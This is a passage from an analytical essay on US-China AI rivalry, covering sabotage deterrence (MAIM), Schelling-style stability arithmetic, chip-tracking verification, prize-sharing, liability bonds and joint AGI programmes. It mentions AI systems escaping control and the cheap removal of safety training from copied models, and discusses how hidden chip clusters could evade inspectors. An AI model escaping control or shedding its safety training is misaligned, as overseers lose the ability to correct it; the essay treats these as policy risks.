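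### The will to carry out the threat

Training an AI model is currently a normal commercial activity, and firing missiles at a data centre is an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would reverse this view in time. They also point out that the victim can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

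Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes would change as governments came to understand superintelligence. In 1930, most people would have found mutual assured destruction absurd. Intelligence agencies and military hackers also need little encouragement to prepare, since spying on rivals and planning to disrupt their technology are already their job. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr complain that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is more so, and that stopping one is self-defence.

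These arguments make cyberattacks a more believable threat than missile strikes. But if fear of an American nuclear response has kept rivals from attacking the power grid, which is Hendrycks and Khoja's own example, it might also keep them from attacking American data centres.

By 2026 some people in Washington were openly discussing physical attacks. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the government to prepare for possible U.S. strikes on Chinese data centres, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes called this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

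People in China noticed the think tank's report, even though it does not commit a government to anything. 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) reported that Stokes wanted the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence such strikes would require. In the headline, an AI expert said Americans were talking this way because they were rattled. The article treated the proposal as American aggression. A threat seen this way may encourage a rival to protect or hide its data centres rather than slow down.

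Delaney has tried to estimate how likely the whole sequence is, assuming that the United States leads and China responds. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that events would unfold as MAIM describes.

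The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. The estimates are personal judgments, and Delaney notes that they are not independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. But they show that MAIM could correctly predict that a frightened state would sabotage its rival, yet be wrong that the rival would back down.

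### Assurance that restraint will be spared

A threat gives a state a reason to stop only if stopping makes it safer. The earlier calculation assumed that holding back was worth nothing. If the rival also holds back, and their shared security is worth 30 to the state, the chance of successful sabotage needed to deter a bid falls from 95 to 67 percent. If the rival instead intends to race on and win, the state would lose 50 from the rival's victory whether it held back or its own bid failed, so sabotage would need a 97 percent chance of success to deter a bid.

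Delaney therefore thinks that the United States would be much more likely to give way if China limited its own AI development too. If China sabotaged American projects while its own raced ahead, the United States would probably escalate. Each side would need a way to check that the other had slowed down, and a side that had already been sabotaged might be reluctant to let inspectors in.

The leader could also promise not to abuse superintelligence, but the promise would face Powell's commitment problem. Delaney suggests building the promise into the AI. The United States could instruct its systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. Delaney suspects the United States would be unwilling to constrain itself so tightly. China would also have to believe that the instructions were real and that the AI would follow them.

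A settlement between the United States and China might not satisfy other nuclear powers, which could see an agreement that let the two countries approach superintelligence together as a joint bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia, whose AI industry is weak. If Russian leaders lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models, they might prefer a preventive war.

### Does vulnerability calm both sides?

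By Schelling's standard, MAIM is stable if neither side gains much by acting first or loses much by waiting. The best argument that it could meet this standard rests on the fact that a state does not need an advanced AI project to sabotage someone else's. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay saw no general reason why losing an AI project would prevent a state from sabotaging the attacker's. The state would still have its spies, hackers and missiles. If they could disable the attacker's project in return, they would act as a kind of second strike, and the attacker would have gained nothing.

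Schelling's footnote on failed surprise shows how much this could help. Let mutual restraint be worth 1, disabling the rival's project without losing one's own be worth 1.5, and the loss of both projects be worth 0. If r is the chance that the victim can respond in kind, the expected gain from a first strike is (1 − r) × 1.5. Peace is then possible as long as P, each side's chance of attacking for no good reason, is below 1 − 1.5(1 − r):

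| Chance that the victim can respond in kind (r) | Highest P that allows peace |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 85% |

If a rival's project stays vulnerable to sabotage, a government also has time to check its evidence. In the earlier example of an intelligence agency, one alarm meant a 15 percent chance that a rival had really made a decisive breakthrough. Suppose the government would lose 100 if nobody stopped such a breakthrough. Sabotage has a 90 percent chance of success and an expected loss of 10 from possible retaliation. If the government attacks after the first alarm, its total expected loss is 11.5. If sabotage will work just as well after an independent second check, the government can wait and attack only if the check confirms the alarm, which reduces the expected loss to 4.7.

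But if the rival's project will soon be protected well enough to cut the chance of successful sabotage to 20 percent, waiting has an expected loss of 14.4. The government should then attack at once, although the alarm is probably false. Attacking at once is the better choice whenever the chance of success after the check is below about 41 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right that a race between hidden and heavily protected projects could produce panic, and that visible, vulnerable projects could reduce it.

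The best argument on the other side is that a government stops being vulnerable to sabotage once it has built a superintelligence. A government with a nuclear second strike can safely wait, but one that waits too long under MAIM may face a rival that already has a superintelligence capable of blocking any sabotage. Mazarr argues that a side that reaches superintelligence before the other attacks can in effect veto the other's threat. In the table, r therefore falls as one side approaches superintelligence. If P is 10 percent for both, peace is possible only while r is above 40 percent. Two governments that saw r falling towards that level would each have a reason to sabotage the other first.

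The leader would also have reason to hide how close it was to finishing, and to hurry, because finishing would make it safe from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney say the United States could resist MAIM by protecting its data centres, concealing its progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. The reader who defended MAIM agreed that a threat of all-out retaliation could work as "effective hardening", but said it would be destabilising. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expect each side to watch the other so anxiously that the result might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

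Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that the race is to blame, not MAIM, and they are largely right about the fear. But countries can choose whether to follow their advice to keep projects vulnerable, and MAIM's critics at RAND recommended the opposite in 2026. Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

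Whether it is safer to protect AI projects or keep them vulnerable depends on what the rivals fear most. The owner of a well-protected data centre no longer has to worry about a surprise attack. If AI improves in many small and uneven steps, as Mazarr expects, the protection need not alarm the rival much either, because no single project is likely to bring dominance. In an intelligence explosion, the rival would see the same protection as a sign that it was about to lose its last chance to intervene. Keeping projects vulnerable would make more sense then, but the leader would also have the most to gain by breaking its promise to do so.

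## What one state can do alone to reduce the fear

A government does not need its rival's agreement to back up its AI models, build spare data centres or promise not to attack. Schelling's work on nuclear weapons offers a test of whether such steps make war less likely. In "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, he argued that a measure is stabilising if it lowers the reward for striking first, even if it leaves more weapons in place.

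By this test, a good retaliatory force is hard to destroy, unlikely to go off by accident, and of little use in a surprise attack, and its owner is under no pressure to fire it quickly. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, accepted the uncomfortable consequence that "inhumane" weapons can be the safest kind to have. A state whose missiles can hit cities but not missile silos has no incentive to fire first, because the enemy's forces would survive to retaliate. Each side then, in effect, holds the other's cities hostage.

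### When more missiles are safer

Schelling's missile example shows why counting weapons is a poor guide to danger. Suppose that each missile carries one warhead and has an even chance of destroying the enemy missile it is fired at. A government will attack only if it expects no more than 20 enemy missiles to survive. With figures chosen for illustration, it would need this many missiles:

| Missiles the victim has | Missiles the attacker needs | Attacker's missiles for each of the victim's |
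|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 240 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 680 | 3.4 |
| 400 | 1,760 | 4.4 |

Cutting both sides' forces from 400 missiles to 50 would make a surprise attack more tempting. With 50 each, a government that secretly builds another 20 can launch a successful first strike. With 400 each, it needs another 1,360, which would be much harder to build or to hide.

Larger forces would do more damage if war came anyway, and they create more chances for accidents. The result also depends on each missile having only one warhead. If each had five, a side with 400 missiles could fire 2,000 warheads, more than the 1,760 it would need to disarm an equal rival.

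### Applying the test to AI

In an AI race, there are two rewards to lower. The laggard might gain by attacking the leader's programme, and the leader, once its AI is good enough, might gain by disarming or coercing the laggard. A measure that lowers one reward can raise the other.

A backup copy of a model in a vault easily passes Schelling's test, because it makes an attack on the leader's data centres less rewarding without adding to what the leader can do to anyone else. Spare data centres are a less clear case. They also help a programme survive an attack, but few companies would leave expensive chips idle in case one came. If the leader uses those chips to train better models, its rival has more to fear.

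A system that is defensive in the ordinary sense can still increase the fear of surprise attack. An AI that tracks submarines harms nobody by itself, but it would make a disarming strike easier. So would a missile shield good enough to protect the attacker from retaliation. An AI that repairs flaws in its owner's software adds less to the fear, although the same skill can find flaws in a rival's software.

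### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AI development into three groups. Denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, punishment makes the consequences worse for the attacker, and reassurance makes peace more attractive.

A government practising denial might harden its data centres, conceal them, defend them against missiles, or spread the work among allies so that no single loss would be crippling. These protections do not depend on a threat that the government might fail to carry out, but it has to pay for them in advance. It also has to protect many different things, because an attacker can pick whatever remains exposed. Hardening a building will not stop a hacker, and neither hardening nor good software will stop someone from bribing or assassinating a researcher.

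Denial also works poorly when an attacker has little to lose. A government might not risk a missile strike with a 5 percent chance of success, but it might readily try a cyberattack with the same odds if it would lose almost nothing by failing. Mueller recommends having people play the attacker to look for weaknesses, since the most serious ones may not be obvious. The defending government may then have to persuade private companies to fix them, even if the fixes make the companies less efficient.

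Punishment can look cheaper because the United States already pays for armed forces that could retaliate. But threatening to damage only the attacker's own AI programme may not deter an attack, because a government that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker programme to destroy the leader's. The leader may therefore have to threaten something worse, and its rival may doubt that the leader would follow through.

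Mueller mentions putting likely targets near civilians as one way to make escalation more believable. This contradicts Delaney's suggestion to build data centres far from towns, and it would endanger people to strengthen a threat. A published red line might also help, but the rival would learn from it how far it can safely go. Neither measure would do much to deter a saboteur who expects to remain anonymous, so Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks valuable under any strategy.

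Reassurance addresses the risk that a government will attack because peace looks as bad as war. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders saw their position worsening and started a disastrous war. The United States could offer a rival a share in AI's benefits, or develop AI with allies who might restrain US actions. Even a group that excluded China might reassure Chinese leaders if they thought the other members would moderate American behaviour.

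Reassurance is limited because reputations change slowly. Suspicious foreigners can usually find some speech or weapons programme that confirms what they already think, and they give more weight to actions than to words. Promises of rewards can also be broken. They work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well, but setting up such an arrangement usually requires the rival's cooperation.

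### Riding out the arrival of AGI

Riding out a nuclear attack means absorbing it and retaliating afterwards, instead of launching as soon as a warning comes in. Frelinger and Mueller borrow the idea for their AGI Rideout strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy's priority is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

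*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post, gives the argument in more detail. It describes the case for an all-out race as depending on five assumptions: the United States will finish first, the benefits will come quickly, rivals will not attack, the lead will last, and society will cope with the disruption. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33 percent. Frelinger and Mueller reject a strategy that needs everything to go right.

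The post describes a proposal for a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up work on countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses. It objects that the proposal relies on the new centre to see threats coming, yet casts doubt on whether anyone can tell when a rival is close to AGI. However, detecting a weapon is a different task from detecting progress towards AGI. A new drone or missile has to be built and tested, which gives spies more to look for than a better training method would. A new cyberweapon might be as hard to detect as the training method.

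Foreign observers could see much of the Rideout strategy. Satellites would show dispersed data centres and separate power supplies, and budgets would show some of the spending. To be deterred, a Chinese planner would need to believe only that an attack would probably fail, whatever the planner thought of American intentions. The countermeasures would be harder to judge because many would be secret and some might also be useful for attack.

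The strategy could help even if China ignored it. An American government that expected to survive a Chinese breakthrough would have less reason to attack China's programme or to deploy an unsafe system in a panic. In Schelling's model of warning systems, one calm government was enough to stop most of the growth in fear.

But confidence that the country can withstand a breakthrough depends on how large the breakthrough is. The anonymous post argues that if AI can rapidly improve itself, resilience might only postpone defeat. It also argues that the strategy would probably cost more than Frelinger and Mueller suggest. Duplicate facilities, extra security and new agencies all take money and engineers away from AI development, which is a disadvantage for a government that also wants to stay ahead.

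### A promise not to attack

Mazarr proposes a broader programme, Resilient Equilibrium, as an alternative to MAIM's threats of sabotage. The United States would adopt a formal doctrine of not attacking rival AI programmes to stop their progress, and would invite China to do the same. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make society more resilient.

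Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. Besides protecting the AI industry, it includes much better cybersecurity, training for the public, protection for power and water systems, and practice at operating when those systems fail. He expects the first serious dangers to come from terrorists, criminals and AI systems that escape control, rather than from a rival that suddenly becomes all-powerful. A country prepared for those dangers would also be harder for a foreign government to coerce.

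A promise not to attack is the part of the programme that China could most easily observe, but it is also the hardest to believe, because a government planning a surprise attack would make the same promise. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and sees them as a basis for further measures. The United States could make its promise somewhat more credible by visibly holding back when it gained an AI capability it could use to coerce others. A record of such restraint would take years to build, and China would notice the restraint only when it knew about the opportunity.

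Other parts of the programme could undermine the promise. The spies who follow China's progress would collect much of the information that saboteurs need. And since the United States already leads, money spent to avoid falling behind could look like an attempt to get further ahead. A later RAND strategy, Freedom of Action, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, has a similar problem. It recommends spending now to keep options open, including on AI safety, crisis plans and technology to verify possible agreements. But its stated purpose includes securing American "geopolitical advantage", and Chinese officials may pay more attention to that than to the rest.

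Mazarr's programme depends less on trust if AI advances as gradually as he expects. He cites reports that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. If they changed their minds, they would need reassurance about what the United States would do after gaining a decisive advantage, as well as about whether it would attack before then.

### A promise not to use a decisive advantage

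Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They argue that such restraint deserves to be weighed against the alternatives, but do not claim it is the best strategy. Its purpose would be to protect the United States, because a frightened adversary might start a war that would be terrible for both sides. They also point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

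An adversary might still doubt American restraint, for two reasons. Consequences serious enough to restrain today's United States might be trivial to a much more powerful one, and a government can change its mind or lose an election. Good evidence of what American leaders want today is therefore only weak evidence of what their successors will do.

A common way to make a promise believable is to do something costly, but the kind of cost matters. Suppose that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government, and that leaving them alone would be worth 0:

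| What the government does beforehand | Payoff from dominating | Payoff from restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Makes a public promise that would cost it 10 to break | 90 | 0 |
| Spends 30 that it can never recover | 70 | −30 |
| Deposits 120 that it will lose if it attacks | −20 | 0 |

Spending 30 makes no difference to the choice because the money is gone either way. Nor does it show that a government is peaceful, since an aggressive one has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm. Only the deposit makes restraint the better choice. If AI later made domination worth 1,000, the deposit would no longer be enough.

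Even a fully convincing signal can stop reassuring an adversary, because intentions can change. In an earlier example, an adversary held back as long as it put its chance of losing its independence at 20 percent or less. Suppose it believes that the current American government is peaceful, but sees a 5 percent chance each year of a lasting turn towards aggression. The cumulative chance of such a turn is 19 percent after four years and 23 percent after five, so the reassurance would last about four years, or one presidential term.

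Most measures that Patell and Guest consider practical today involve laws, institutions and published rules. Developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that define how their models should behave. Foreigners could read these documents and test the public models, but they could not tell whether a secret model followed the same rules. Anyone with a copy of a model can also cheaply remove the training that makes it follow these rules. And a model that refused to help with conquest might still make scientific discoveries that someone else could use for that purpose.

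Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, including one without nuclear weapons, and could close loopholes that let presidents delay telling it about covert operations. Foreign governments could easily see such a law, and repealing it would take some effort. It would need careful wording, though. One earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might last an hour and involve no soldiers. Foreign governments would also remember that the Trump administration bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 without asking Congress, and said it did not need to ask.

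Some of these measures could cause alarm themselves. If the Pentagon announced special rules for secret weapons designed by AI, an adversary might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would do more to limit American power. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely in peacetime. The rival could verify that the chips were there, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked the rival. But American forces might seize the chips or disable the host's controls at the start of an attack, so the arrangement would work best if the host could destroy the chips very quickly.

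Another idea is to build weapons that cannot start a war, such as missiles with software that disables them if they enter a rival's airspace. A permanent limit would be a mistake by Schelling's standard, because the missiles could not retaliate either. The software would therefore have to detect an enemy attack and then unlock the missiles. The owner might trick it into unlocking them for a first strike, or an enemy might trick it into keeping them locked. The rival would also have to be sure that the owner had no missiles without the software.

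A variant would automatically shut down important American systems, such as the power supply to military data centres, after an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the Iran nuclear deal, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm would be much worse than in a sanctions dispute, since it could disarm the United States during a crisis.

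Patell and Guest doubt that the United States would accept such drastic limits today, and they think less may be needed. Suppose an adversary sees an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use it to destroy other states. Multiplied together, these put the danger at 28 percent. If modest measures cut the 50 percent to 30 percent, the danger would fall to about 17 percent. That is below the 20 percent limit, so the adversary would still distrust the United States but not enough to attack.

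### When protection looks like preparation

Hiding and hardening AI facilities makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it can also make a rival more anxious to attempt one. The anonymous post on AGI Rideout warns that Chinese leaders might see American hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr's proposals have the same conflict, because they promise transparency but also recommend that the United States conceal and disperse parts of its AI industry. Mueller accepts that a country cannot both fully protect its AI programme and reassure others by leaving it vulnerable.

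The earlier example can show when protection helps. The adversary should attack if the chance that the attack succeeds, multiplied by the chance that it would otherwise lose its independence, is more than 20 percent. With invented estimates, protection could have these effects:

| State of the leader's programme | Chance that an attack succeeds | Adversary's fear of losing its independence | Product | Does the adversary attack? |
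|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 90% | 20% | 18% | No |
| Protected, with little alarm | 50% | 30% | 15% | No |
| Protected, with great alarm | 40% | 60% | 24% | Yes |
| Protection still under construction | 90% | 30% | 27% | Yes |

Protection helps if it reduces the chance of a successful attack by a larger factor than it increases the adversary's fear. In the second row these factors are 1.8 and 1.5, so protection helps, but in the third they are 2.25 and 3, so it does not. Hiding a facility is more likely to fail this test than strengthening it, because the adversary has to guess what is inside. A government could reduce the guesswork, as with submarines, by disclosing how many large data centres it has and what they are for, while keeping the location of its backups secret.

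Larsen, Dean and colleagues take the opposite approach in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. In it, all AI research is public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deliberately leave their computing power vulnerable to destruction by one another. This would reduce rivals' fear of hidden projects, but one state could hardly do it alone. A government that exposed its data centres while its rival protected its own would only make itself easier to attack. Mueller notes that deliberate vulnerability would also be difficult for the United States to arrange, because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private companies.

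Boasting less may be an easier way to reduce a rival's fear. Mueller advises a leading country with a nervous rival not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. The American government could follow this advice immediately, but AI companies speak more loudly on the subject and want to impress investors. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" was also unhelpful.

The last row of the table shows the danger, familiar from MAIM, that an adversary will attack before the protection is finished. The best time to build protection is therefore early, while few governments believe a decisive advantage is close. If a government starts late, backups are a better choice than bunkers, because it can copy a model and hide the drives before a rival has time to react.

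## What rivals could agree on

A government can hide backup copies of its models without asking anyone. It needs a rival's cooperation to inspect the rival's data centres or to share the benefits of AGI. Such agreements change different parts of the problem:

| Agreement | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Verification | How reliably each side can tell whether the other is close to a breakthrough |
| Shared benefits | How much the winner gains by coming first |
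| Limits on pace | How long each side has to respond |
| Direct communication | Whether a government can check an alarm before it acts |

Most agreements that rivals could reach depend on verification. A limit on the pace of AI development, for example, would reassure neither side unless each could see that the other was complying.

### Counting chips

Many verification proposals start with chips, because nobody can train a large model without them and few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors should track chips from the factory through every resale instead of searching for data centres. A state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, because each cluster would use too little electricity to stand out. The same amount of computing also takes less power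 every year.

The danger of a hidden cluster depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Training runs would then take this long:

| Hidden chips | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| 5,000 | 2 months | 19 months |
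| 50,000 | 6 days | 2 months |

Newer chips would be faster. A cluster small enough to hide could reach 10²⁵ operations, the regulatory threshold Anthropic recommends, in about two months.

Many chips are already hard to locate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. It attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. If a state had secretly bought 1 percent of this last group, it could fill six clusters of 5,000 chips each.

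Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, but small ones are much harder to tell from other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that between 1,325 and 30,000 sites could hold the equivalent of 1,000 chips, counting only buildings already labelled as data centres. The search would be easier if an agreement controlled every new chip from the day it took effect, because inspectors would then have to find the existing hidden chips only once.

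### Finding out what the chips are doing

Even if inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to learn how the owners use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends several overlapping methods, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat them all. Cameras could show whether anyone had moved chips or tampered with monitoring equipment. Inspectors could visit data centres during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites. Suppliers' records might reveal a secret data centre, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips.

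In principle, the chips could report on themselves, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with an explanation of how to enforce it, points out that current chips lack the necessary tracking software and probably could not resist tampering by a state. It also suggests conventional methods, such as interviewing staff and having police pose as chip smugglers. Tests of finished models would add evidence about what they can do, but only for models that developers hand over.

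Rival states have never run such an inspection system, so there is no record from which to estimate how soon inspectors would notice a breach. As an invented example, suppose that 200 people know about a hidden training run, and that each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in any month. The chance that somebody reports a two-month run is 87 percent. If only 20 people know, it is 18 percent. Whistleblowers would therefore become less useful as AI took over more of the research and fewer people needed to know about a hidden run.

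### The dead zone

Inspectors might also learn too much. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, explain why this is a bigger problem for AI than for most weapons.

Arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military equipment from civilian equipment at a distance, as they usually can with ships and aircraft. Nuclear technology is harder to control. The same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States accept this because nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a visit reveals little about, for example, a country's tanks.

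Limits on AI would be hard to verify without exposing secrets. The same software can organise deliveries or coordinate a swarm of attack drones, so inspectors would have to look closely. But companies and armies are building AI into almost everything, so inspections could expose much more than the agreement covered. A rival might learn a better training method, or discover how an army uses AI and where it is vulnerable. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of problems a "dead zone" for arms control, and they consider proposals for an AI version of the IAEA fundamentally flawed.

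Their argument is strongest against inspecting the models themselves. Counting chips and checking floor plans would reveal much less, although a complete list of a country's data centres would be useful to a saboteur. Inspectors could also verify less this way. They could enforce a limit on the number of chips, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that bans on particular kinds of development require more detailed methods.

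### A cartel to label military AI

Vaynman and Volpe would concentrate on keeping military AI recognisable instead of trying to control AI itself. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set standards for AI in weapons. Members might put cryptographic watermarks in their military systems, run them on separate networks, or require that people be able to follow the systems' reasoning. Countries outside the cartel would have to meet the standards to obtain its military AI.

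Governments have separated military from civilian technology before, without meaning to help arms control. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground. This made the missiles much easier to identify.

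Companies might join such a cartel for commercial reasons. Governments buy a lot of AI and could refuse to buy from companies that stayed out. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it could have lost $600 million a year if other countries had shut it out of regulated markets.

The cartel would do little to reduce the fear behind an AGI race. A watermark can identify a military drone, but a rival may be more afraid of a civilian model that does AI research. The absence of a watermark proves nothing, since a cheater could leave it out. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their plan needs conditions in which no state can keep a large secret lead for long and AGI does not let whoever gets it first eliminate its adversaries. The cartel could calm ordinary military competition, but it would probably fail if governments came to believe that AGI would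 give them a decisive advantage.

### Sharing the prize

Rivals could also make winning less important. In Tan's model, a country certain that its rival is about to deploy will deploy first if AGI is worth more than I/((1 − 2S)π). Here I is the cost of deploying, π is the chance that the system is safe, and S is the loser's share of the benefits.

A planner who cared about both countries would wait until AGI was worth (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, where D is each country's loss from a catastrophe. Setting the two thresholds equal gives the share that would make a racing country as careful as the planner:

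**S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).**

With I at 1, D at 100 and π at 0.5, the winner would have to give away 49.5 percent of the benefits. A worse catastrophe would bring that share closer to half.

If there is some chance that the rival will wait, smaller shares become more useful. With the same numbers, a country would deploy only if AGI were worth more than this:

| Loser's share | Rival certain to deploy | 90% likely to deploy | 50% likely to deploy |
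|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 12 | 52 |
| 25% | 4 | 23 | 83 |
| 40% | 10 | 50 | 130 |
| 49.5% | 202 | 202 | 202 |

An almost equal split works even if the rivals don't trust each other at all, but a 25 percent share does little unless each thinks the other might hold back.

Tan suggests a treaty with a windfall clause, in which each side promises to share the profits of AGI if it succeeds. By then, however, the winner might be strong enough to break the promise, which is Powell's commitment problem again. The promise would be easier to believe if the rival received some benefits in advance, such as chips or access to models, but the rival could use these to race. The winner also can't share one part of the prize, its power to disarm the loser.

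### Making the leader liable

Tan proposes a bond to address the cost side. Before deploying AGI, a developer would deposit a large sum with an independent custodian and forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Because only the leader pays, this cost does not cancel out as the catastrophe does.

Suppose the leader loses a bond of B if its system turns out to be unsafe, and the winner takes all. The threshold for deployment becomes (I + (1 − π)B)/π, which equals the planner's threshold when B = 2D. In the example, the bond would have to be 200.

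In Tan's equations, the leader loses the bond only if the system fails, but the proposed custodian would keep it after any uncertified deployment, even a harmless one. A certain loss is a stronger deterrent, so a bond of 100 would then be enough.

Tan acknowledges that nobody could post a bond twice as large as the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks bonds would work best against disasters that society could survive. Even a small bond would help, since by Tan's equation a bond of 20 raises the threshold in the example from 2 to 22.

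A government could require its own companies to post bonds and enforce the rule in its courts. No court has that power over the United States and China, so they would need a certifier they both trusted and a custodian that could keep either from seizing the bonds. A leader that expected to dominate the world might also consider the bond worth paying, which is why Tan would combine liability with a shared prize.

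### When one side could finish in weeks

An agreement that has held for years may fail once either side could finish AGI in a few weeks. Breaking it can succeed if

**time to finish < time to detect + time to respond.**

Suppose both sides agree to stop 12 months of work short of a decisive system. If inspectors need three months to notice a breach and the other side needs another four to respond, the other side can stop a cheat with five months to spare. But if ordinary research halves the remaining work every year, a cheat who waits a year will need only six months and will finish before the other side can respond.

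The parties could restore the margin by tightening the limit or putting some of their chips into storage. But they would have to keep making concessions, and a side that refused one might seem to be preparing to cheat.

Detection also has to be much better when the prize is decisive. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 10 to a state, and that cheating is worth nothing if the other side stops it. If successful cheating is worth 20, a 50 percent chance of being stopped is enough to deter the state. If successful cheating is worth 1,000, that chance has to be 99 percent.

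Near the end of the race, inspections could even start a sprint by showing the laggard that it is about to lose. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, though a state tempted to break out of the agreement might also expect to keep the whole prize.

Starting inspections early still helps. Vaynman and Volpe point out that Iran found it much harder to hide nuclear work because it had already accepted international safeguards. A state that wants to cheat on an established agreement has to evade inspectors who know what its industry normally looks like.

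### Building AGI together

If rivals built AGI in a single programme, neither would have to fear the other finishing first. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, a satellite consortium that the United States founded with other countries in 1964. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller mentions a looser option, in which American and Chinese companies would develop some AI together and exchange technology.

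The consortium would reduce mutual fear the most if both the United States and China joined. But it depends on a ban everywhere else, so its members would still have to search for hidden clusters. A project modelled on Intelsat would be easier to start because the United States could begin with its allies. If China stayed outside, it would face a stronger opponent, although the allies might restrain the United States. Cooperation between companies requires the least trust, but it would leave both national programmes in place.

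A member of a joint programme could also learn its methods and then leave to finish alone. The programme could partly guard against this by dividing its strongest model among its members so that nobody could run it without the others, like Schelling's partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. This safeguard would fail if one member made a complete copy of the model.

Rivals would also have to agree on who gives up what first. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted the controls, and the plan failed. A country leading in AI would have a similar reason to keep its own programme until the joint one was ready, and its rivals would have reason to object, as the Soviet Union did.

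### The hotline between the United States and China

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

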